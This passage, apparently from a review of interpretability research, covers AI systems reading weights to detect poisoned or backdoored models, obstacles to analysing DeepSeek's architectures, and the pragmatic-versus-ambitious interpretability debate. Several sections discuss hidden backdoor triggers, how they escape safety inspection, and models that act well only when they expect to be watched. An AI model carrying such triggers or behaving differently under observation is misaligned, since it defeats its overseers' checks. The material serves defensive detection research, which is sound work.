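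Claude multiplied each head's OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding, then measured how strongly the head copied answer labels such as "A" and "B". This is effectively a MAPS-style score for copying labels. In each pair, late heads copied the labels much more strongly in one model than in the other. Claude attempted each pair twice, so the result comes from only three independent cases. The heads Claude named also failed Kundu's check, which measured how much more they attended to the user's suggestion in the altered model. When Claude could see attention patterns, it named different heads in earlier layers, and these passed.

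Goworek and colleagues set harder tests. They trained language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them to produce gibberish after a particular keyword. They also made adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra had to pick the harmful member of each pair by reading the numbers as text, without running code:

| Harmful member of the pair | Correct |
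|---|---|
| Language model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Language model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two settings |

Guessing would get half of them right, so only the first and third rows are good evidence of detection. Astra did not find the trigger or describe the harmful behaviour in any of these tests.

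In the first row, Astra noticed that the embeddings of some rare special tokens had been trained in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, and it took these tokens to be the trigger. The difference was a real trace of the training data, but the tokens more probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the entire vocabulary.

Kabra and colleagues also trained their language model to answer questions about tiny transformers with harmless defects, such as dead neurons. They then tested it on transformers with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that force a chosen output. The chance that a backdoored network got a higher suspicion score than a clean one was 0.93 for a standard backdoor that works through attention, 0.81 across four kinds of backdoor, and 0.74 for a kind that largely bypasses attention. Guessing would give 0.5.

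At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the method also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have one. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate transformers lowered the overall result from 0.81 to 0.73, so learning to calculate a network's output didn't help the reader diagnose it. Putting every weight into a language model's input also becomes impractical for networks with more than a few million parameters.

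### Reading scores and repairs

Marasini and colleagues compared several language models on 42 tasks, with networks ranging from 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. Ten of the tasks test reading, including identifying what a small network learned to control, finding induction heads in a transformer without its embeddings, and using a change in weights to work out what concept a model was fine-tuned on. In these tasks, the language models could calculate with the weights but not run the network. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1, Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 0.470. Each model had only one or two attempts per task, and a run that broke the rules scored zero.

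Scores for repairing networks were much lower, between 0.187 and 0.571. In another set of tasks, readers had to determine whether a model lacked a skill or had it but was blocked from using it. No reader scored above 0.5 on these, and the Claude models did about as well as guessing. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know what a released model could do after a small change.

A successful repair also doesn't show that the editor understood the weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B scores badly on a mathematics test mainly because it repeats itself until it runs out of space. Takehi's group reported that Astra raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1% by removing an internal direction linked to the repetition. In Kundu's replication, Claude raised it from 6.7% to 58.1% with a different edit. This edit made the output more random, lowered the logit of "Wait" and raised the logit of the marker that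 ends the model's reasoning. Both Astra and Claude had results from running the model on practice problems, and Claude identified the repetition from the first batch of answers.

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had frontier models edit weaker models so that the weaker models could do a task without examples in the prompt. In most runs, the frontier model first ran the weaker model with examples, measured how the residual stream shifted, and wrote that shift into the weights.

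## DeepSeek's models and the obstacles to reading them

Researchers have read single attention heads in released models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into parts has only 67 million. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of models 10,000 times as large as that one. Anyone with enough storage can download the weights and multiply the matrices, but many of the matrix products used to read smaller transformers don't have quite the same meaning in DeepSeek's models.

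### What DeepSeek publishes

DeepSeek's main models are mixtures of experts. A layer has hundreds of small feed-forward blocks, called experts, in place of a single larger one, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the architecture that V3 shares with R1, the reasoning model of January 2025. R1's weights differ from V3's because DeepSeek trained it further, partly by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek then redesigned much of the network, first in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and again in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

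| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Layers | Experts per layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 61 | 256 (in 58 layers) | 8 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 43 | 256 | 6 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 | 384 | 6 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | 40 | 384 | 6 |

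Each of these expert layers also has one shared expert, which processes every token.

DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026. The newest open weights are for a minor update, V4.1-Flash-1017, which Bloomberg's *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* dates to 17 October. DeepSeek offers them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. In November, *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reported that a larger model, V4.1-Pro, seemed to be in limited testing, based on a developer's own benchmark.

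DeepSeek withholds its training data, and its reports describe the data in too little detail for anyone outside the company to rebuild the corpus. They give totals (14.8 trillion tokens for V3, about 33 trillion for V4-Pro and 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash) and broad categories. *DeepSeek-V4* lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* adds that the corpus has seven text-only tokens for every multimodal one and that DeepSeek filtered out low-quality text written by other models.

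DeepSeek may also publish fewer weights in future. Under a policy from December 2026, it will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company can release a model that is weaker than the best open-weight one. A model in the highest tier needs documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin before release. People could therefore be unable to download the models they most want to inspect. Weights already public remain available for study even after DeepSeek stops serving the model, as it began to do with V4-Pro in September.

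### Hundreds of experts in every layer

A router holds one vector r for each expert. It compares each of these vectors with the residual stream x, and in V4 the score of expert i is

```
sᵢ = √ln(1 + e^(rᵢ·x))

output = shared expert(x) + Σ gᵢ·expertᵢ(x)
```

The sum runs over the six experts that the router picks, and gᵢ is expert i's share, based on its score. A correction that keeps the load roughly equal across experts also affects which experts are picked, but not their shares. Each expert is a gated block with three matrices, like those Sharkey proposed simplifying into bilinear blocks.

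A reader can treat rᵢ much like a neuron's input weights. If somebody has found a direction for a property, such as "this token is part of a date", the dot product of that direction and rᵢ shows how strongly the property pushes a token towards expert i. But the router chooses experts by comparing their scores, so a high score doesn't mean that expert i gets the token.

Small changes to a layer's input can also switch whole sets of weights on or off. Suppose a layer has two experts with router vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and uses only the one with the higher score. The input (3, 2.9) goes to the first expert and (3, 3.1) goes to the second, and the two experts may have nothing in common. An experimenter who makes this 0.2 edit to the residual stream changes both the expert used and its input, and has to check which of the two caused any change in the output.

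For the same reason, a virtual weight from a neuron in one expert to a neuron in a later expert exists only for tokens that pass through both experts. When each token goes to six of 384 equally busy experts in a layer, one token in 64 reaches any particular expert. If the choices in two layers were independent, one token in 4,096 would reach a particular pair of experts, one in each layer.

The first three layers of V4 are an exception, because a fixed hash function assigns experts there based on the token's identity rather than the residual stream. A reader could therefore list every token that a given expert processes without running the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes standard routed layers throughout, so that model seems to have dropped hash routing.

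Routing may still help with reading the weights. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters on each token, so its router already supplies a coarse version of what parameter decomposition looks for. But each of V4-Pro's 23,424 experts has about 66 million weights (3 × 7,168 × 3,072), nearly as many as the whole model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

### Attention to compressed text

In an ordinary transformer, UOVE gives the effect of attending to any token. This relies on a head reading each earlier position separately. V4 saves memory by merging positions, so that it can process texts of up to a million tokens. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, which also draws on the four tokens before them, and others merge every 128. If cⱼ is the vector that token j offers, the entry is

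```
entry = Σ sⱼ ⊙ cⱼ
```

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and softmax sets the shares sⱼ separately for each of 512 channels. The shares depend on all the tokens in the block.

Suppose "France" has a value of 4 in one channel and its neighbour has a value of −2. With equal shares, the merged value is 1, of which "France" contributes 2. If the neighbour's score is higher by 2, the shares become 0.12 and 0.88. The merged value is then −1.28, and "France" contributes only 0.48. Other channels can have very different shares, so the direction of the contribution changes as well as its size. The row for "France" in a token-to-token table would show the token's effect before the shares are applied, not the contribution that reaches a head.

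In the layers that merge four tokens, a small scoring network called an indexer then ranks the merged entries, and V4-Pro's heads attend only to the 1,024 highest-ranked. The rest contribute nothing, however well they match a head's query. Each entry also serves as both key and value, and all 128 heads in a layer share it. So QᵀK, which describes where a head attends, and OV, which describes what it moves, are no longer independent.

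The most recent 128 tokens are easier to handle because every layer also reads them individually. A circuit that uses nearby tokens, like the one for closing an angle bracket, could survive in a recognisable form. Retrieving a fact from 50 pages earlier would involve merging and selection.

V4.1-Flash is simpler in some ways. Its first 20 layers, apart from two that attend only to recent tokens, merge tokens in pairs, and its last 20 don't merge them at all. Only four layers compute long-range entries, three in the first half and one in the second, and the other 34 layers that use long-range entries reuse these. This leaves only four sets of long-range keys and values to interpret.

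This sharing also rules out many possible circuits, as a reader can tell from the design alone. All long-range attention in the second half of V4.1-Flash reads the output of layer 20. If layer 25 writes something at one position, later layers can read it directly only from the next 127 positions. An induction circuit with both heads in the second half would therefore have to relay information through several layers to work over long distances.

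### Normalisation and four-bit numbers

Besides the usual rescaling of the residual stream, V4 normalises every query and every merged entry just before comparing them. Leaving out the merging and the learned scale factors, the attention score becomes proportional to

```
(Qx · Ky) / (|Qx|·|Ky|)
```

The length |Ky| depends on everything in y, so features no longer contribute separately to the score. Suppose one feature gives a key the value (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). If an unrelated feature adds (0, 4), the key becomes (3, 4), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The first feature has lost 40% of its effect, although its own weight hasn't changed. Bushnaq and colleagues' formula for pairs of query and key subcomponents would need the same correction.

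Low-precision weights are a less serious obstacle than they may seem. V4 stores its routed experts in a four-bit format (FP4), and V3 stores most of its weights in an eight-bit one. Four bits allow 16 codes, which usually stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, multiplied by a scale shared by a group of neighbouring weights. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.036 becomes 0.04 and one of 0.002 becomes 0.

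The released V4 model uses expert weights rounded to four bits. DeepSeek simulated this rounding during the later part of training, so the model had a chance to adapt to it. Someone who multiplies the published matrices is therefore analyzing the same weights the model uses. The format matters more for methods that need gradients or small adjustments, because four bits usually can't represent a 1% change in a weight. Researchers would first have to convert the matrices to a finer format, which takes four times the memory at 16 bits.

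### Four residual streams

V4 replaces the residual stream with four parallel streams. Elhage and colleagues' virtual weights rely on each block simply adding its output to one running total, where any later block can read it. Write X for the four streams, stacked as rows, and F for an attention or expert block. The two designs are

```
ordinary:   x_new = x + F(x)
V4:         X_new = B·X + C·F(A·X)
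```

A is a row of four numbers that mixes the streams into one input for the block. C is a column of four numbers that distributes the block's output among the streams, and B is a 4×4 table that mixes the streams with one another. The model recomputes all three for every token.

This looks as though it would destroy virtual weights, but it changes them less than one might expect. A, B and C mix whole streams and never mix the dimensions within a stream. If block l writes a vector y, the part of it that reaches a later block m directly is

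```
α·y,    α = A_m · B_(m−1) ⋯ B_(l+1) · C_l
```

The product α is a single number. In an example with two streams, C is (1, 0.5), and B keeps 80% of each stream and adds 20% of the other. After one mixing step, the streams hold 0.9y and 0.6y. A later block with A = (0.5, 0.1) receives 0.45y + 0.06y = 0.51y. On another token, where A is (0.1, 0.9), it receives 0.63y.

The direction of y is the same in both cases, so the usual matrix product still gives the virtual weight up to the factor α. DeepSeek makes every entry of A, B and C positive, keeps the entries of A below 1 and those of C below 2, and makes each row of B add up to 1, so α is always between 0 and 8. A virtual weight can grow or shrink from token to token, but it can't change sign.

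A list of the largest virtual weights is less reliable, because α varies with the blocks and the text. Part of each coefficient is a fixed number stored in the weights, so a reader could compute a default α for every pair of blocks without running the model. The variable part was small at the start of training, but *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't report how large it became. V4.1-Flash reads the streams with coefficients from the previous block, which is faster and doesn't affect this argument.

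### A memory that a reader can look up

V4.1-Flash has a memory called Engram that seems unusually suitable for reading without running the model. Engram consists of the model's 196 billion extra parameters, and DeepSeek designed it to separate memorised facts from computation. The model takes the last two, three and four tokens, converts each group into addresses in large tables, and passes the vectors stored there to the second and fifteenth layers.

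The memory addresses depend only on the tokens, so a reader could enter "New York City" and retrieve the same vectors the model would, then multiply them by later matrices to see which words they make more likely. How much of the memory the model uses would remain uncertain, because a gate sets that amount based on the context.

The tables also store unrelated phrases in the same entry. About 128,000 tokens make some 16 billion possible pairs, but each table has only about 16 million entries, so around 1,000 possible pairs share each one. The model reduces the confusion by looking up every phrase in eight tables of different sizes, since two phrases that share an entry in one table will rarely share one in all eight. This resembles superposition, except that the rule for which phrases share an entry is public.

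A table of short phrases probably holds something closer to the link between "numpy" and "np" than to a world model. It can store the fact that one name tends to follow another, but it can't track a chess position.

### What researchers have found inside R1

Most interpretability work on DeepSeek's models uses R1's activations. Goodfire trained two sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter model, one using general reasoning text and the other using mathematics. It published its first results in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). The autoencoders produced features for behaviours such as backtracking, where R1 abandons a line of reasoning and tries another.

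Goodfire also strengthened some features to see whether R1's behaviour changed. This often had no effect until R1 had written its usual opening, which restates what the user wants. Strengthening a feature too much sometimes returned R1 to its normal behaviour instead of exaggerating the change. These experiments show that R1 uses some of the features, but they don't show how its weights compute them. Backtracking is also part of how R1 works through a problem, rather than a state of the domain the problem is about.

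In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson and colleagues (2025) gave R1 pairs of sentences containing the same word and compared which experts the routers chose for it. The sets of experts overlapped more when the word had the same meaning in both sentences than when it had different meanings, such as "bank" meaning the side of a river in one and a financial institution in the other. This difference was larger in R1 than in the smaller mixture-of-experts models they tested. R1's routers therefore respond to meaning as well as spelling. The experiment shows which experts processed the word, but not what they did with it.

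*Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by intervening. The researchers looked for experts that R1 tends to use around the tokens that mark its reasoning, then increased the influence of two of them. R1's accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions improved. This is evidence that the two experts matter, but it doesn't show what the roughly 44 million weights in each one compute.

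None of the three studies interprets the weights in R1's expert matrices. Many other papers with "R1" in the title examine the distilled models that DeepSeek released with R1, which are versions of Qwen and Llama, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate R1's answers. These models have no routed experts, so analyzing their weights explains little about R1's.

### How much larger the task is

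V3's routed experts contain 58 × 256 × 3 = 44,544 matrices, and V4-Pro's contain 61 × 384 × 3 = 70,272. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices. Skipping the routed experts would leave out about 97% of the parameters in either model.

The number of subcomponents would grow too. Each of the 24 matrices has a shorter side of 768, so splitting them all exactly into rank-one subcomponents takes up to 18,432. The decomposition used about 10,000, or 54% of that. V3's expert matrices have a shorter side of 2,048. There is no particular reason to expect the same share in V3, but if it held, the expert matrices would have about 49 million subcomponents in use. A person labelling one a minute would need about 400 working years. Even a tenth as many would be too many to label by hand.

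The connections between features are harder to read than the features themselves because there are so many more of them. If a researcher found a million features in each of two layers, the table of virtual weights between the layers would have 10¹² entries, about 3,000 times as many as in Turner and colleagues' entire one-layer model. In that model, 2.43% of the sampled weights accounted for 90% of the helpfulness. The same percentage would leave 24 billion weights to read for this one pair of layers, and a 61-layer model has 1,830 pairs.

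The cost of finding the parts is large but not unimaginable. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network eight times the size of their model on 13 billion tokens. For V3, the same ratio would mean a network of 5.4 trillion weights. Each expert in V3 sees only one token in 32, so giving every expert as much text would take about 416 billion tokens. Training usually takes about six operations per weight per token:

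```
decomposing V3:   6 × 5.4 trillion × 416 billion   ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵
training V3:      6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion   ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴
```

By this estimate, the decomposition would take about four times as much computation as training V3 did. The estimate leaves out the adversarial search, which needs repeated passes through the model, and assumes that the method needs no changes for larger models. A less computationally demanding way to predict which parts matter could greatly reduce the total, and so could decomposing only what one task needs, as Vigouroux and Sharkey did.

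More computing power could therefore deal with much of the difference in scale, because researchers could use it to do the training, store the tables and run other language models to label the parts. The new attention and residual designs also seem manageable, though they need new mathematics more than bigger computers.

### Coordinates that nobody has labelled

More computation would help less in working out what a model's parts represent. Hinton knew which person each input unit represented, and the kernels in the Sokoban network correspond to directions on the board. In a DeepSeek model, only the input and output tokens have known meanings. A vector in the thirtieth layer might represent a legal concept, a habit of French spelling or nothing a person would recognise.

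An optimiser can search for directions that give a simple description, as it would for the four rooms in rotated coordinates. But someone has to define "simple", and different starting points can lead to different answers, as Bushnaq and colleagues found. More computing power could produce more decompositions, but it wouldn't establish which of them, if any, matched the concepts the model uses.

Language models can propose labels quickly, but somebody has to test them, because a plausible label can come from memory, as in Ahmed's tests. The tests that worked best on small networks used the label to predict an unexpected behaviour. It would be difficult to reliably automate the design of such tests for millions of parts.

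### Missing data

Turner and colleagues separate useful connections from interference weights with two scores, both of which are averages over text, so a researcher without DeepSeek's training data has to use other text. Public web pages would probably be enough to identify most of the weights that matter for common words and grammar. But a weight could score zero on those pages if it matters only for a rare programming library, or for the long records of agents using computers, which DeepSeek included in its later corpora.

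One partial solution is to generate the text with the model itself. Training makes a base model's output resemble its training data, and DeepSeek released the base version of V3 as well as the finished one. With enough samples, a researcher could approximate the missing averages. However, material that is rare in the training data would also be rare in the samples. If a weight matters for one token in ten billion, a sample of ten billion tokens has about a 37% chance of containing no such tokens. The corpus of V4.1-Flash would contain roughly 4,500 of them, perhaps enough for the model to learn from.

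A hidden trigger is the hardest case. If a phrase makes a model behave harmfully but never appears in the sample, the weights that detect it will look useless. A reader who discarded every low-scoring weight would throw away what a safety inspection was meant to find. More sampling helps with uncommon material, but it may still miss a phrase that someone chose to be hard to guess.

### No answer key for the world

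Researchers studying Othello-GPT could compute the true board after every move, and those studying the taxi model had a map of Manhattan. They could use these known answers to train probes, choose edits and recognise mistakes. Nobody has a corresponding list of everything in the world that a DeepSeek model might represent.

Even a complete list of facts wouldn't be enough for a language model to predict what people write, which includes fiction, lies and outdated advice. If Paul believes that a shop is open and the narrator has mentioned that it closed an hour ago, the next sentence may depend on Paul's belief, on the truth or on both. A good predictor has to represent the two separately. With a probe for only the true state of the shop, researchers could miss the model's representation of Paul's belief or mistake it for an error.

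Narrow domains avoid this problem. A researcher could give R1 a list of chess moves, use an ordinary program to compute the position, and look for directions that encode each square. Comparing those directions with the router vectors and expert matrices would be the same kind of work as Nanda's on Othello-GPT, on a much larger scale. Success would show that R1 has what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a local world model, but not that it has a single model of the world or represents anything else in the same way.

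### Whether to aim for full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying despite these obstacles or choose another goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for choosing another goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neel Nanda, who leads the team, knows successful reverse engineering firsthand, having worked out the algorithm in the addition network. The team wants more researchers to start from a problem that matters for the safety of powerful AI, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first.

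Their best evidence is that simple methods often work better than complex ones. When the team compared methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, linear probes did better than probes built on sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to reveal the model's own concepts. They also point to Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, then checked whether the model behaved worse when it was less likely to notice it was being tested. This gave useful information about a frontier model without anyone knowing how its weights worked.

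Partial success is also more useful under this approach. A probe that catches most harmful requests helps even if nobody understands the rest of the model, whereas an explanation of 90% of a model's computation is less reassuring because the dangerous part may be in the remaining 10%. The practical argument is even stronger for DeepSeek's models, because a team can train a probe on R1 today, and the probe works the same way whether the attention layers merge four tokens or none.

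Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, made the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the choice to fixing a computer program, where a programmer can either print a few values and guess what went wrong or use a debugger to watch what the program does. Printing values gives a little information at a time, and a wrong assumption can go unnoticed through many rounds. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be acting well because it has good aims or because it expects to be watched.

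Gao also argues that future systems may differ a lot from current ones, so researchers should look for knowledge that will carry over. A probe depends on the examples used to train it and may stop working without warning when a model changes. Researchers who understand a mechanism can predict where it will fail, as they did for the bracket-counting circuit on long lists.

Work on parameter decomposition adds some reasons for optimism. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of parts in use depended little on how many they allowed. Vigouroux and Sharkey could edit parts by hand with predictable results. The adversarial test also measures how badly a decomposition fails, so researchers can tell whether their decompositions are improving.

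Much of the disagreement is about how soon a full reading is needed and how much of a model can remain unexplained. For models like R1, the evidence so far supports the pragmatic side on both points. Even the decomposed four-layer model loses much of what the original learned, and no comparable decomposition exists for a network with routed experts. Gao's own method takes a lot of compute and produces a new model, so it doesn't explain weights that DeepSeek has already released.

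But the pragmatic approach leaves open some questions that can be answered only from the weights, such as what rule R1 might use to get from one chess position to the next, and whether that rule would still hold in a game unlike any the researchers had tried.
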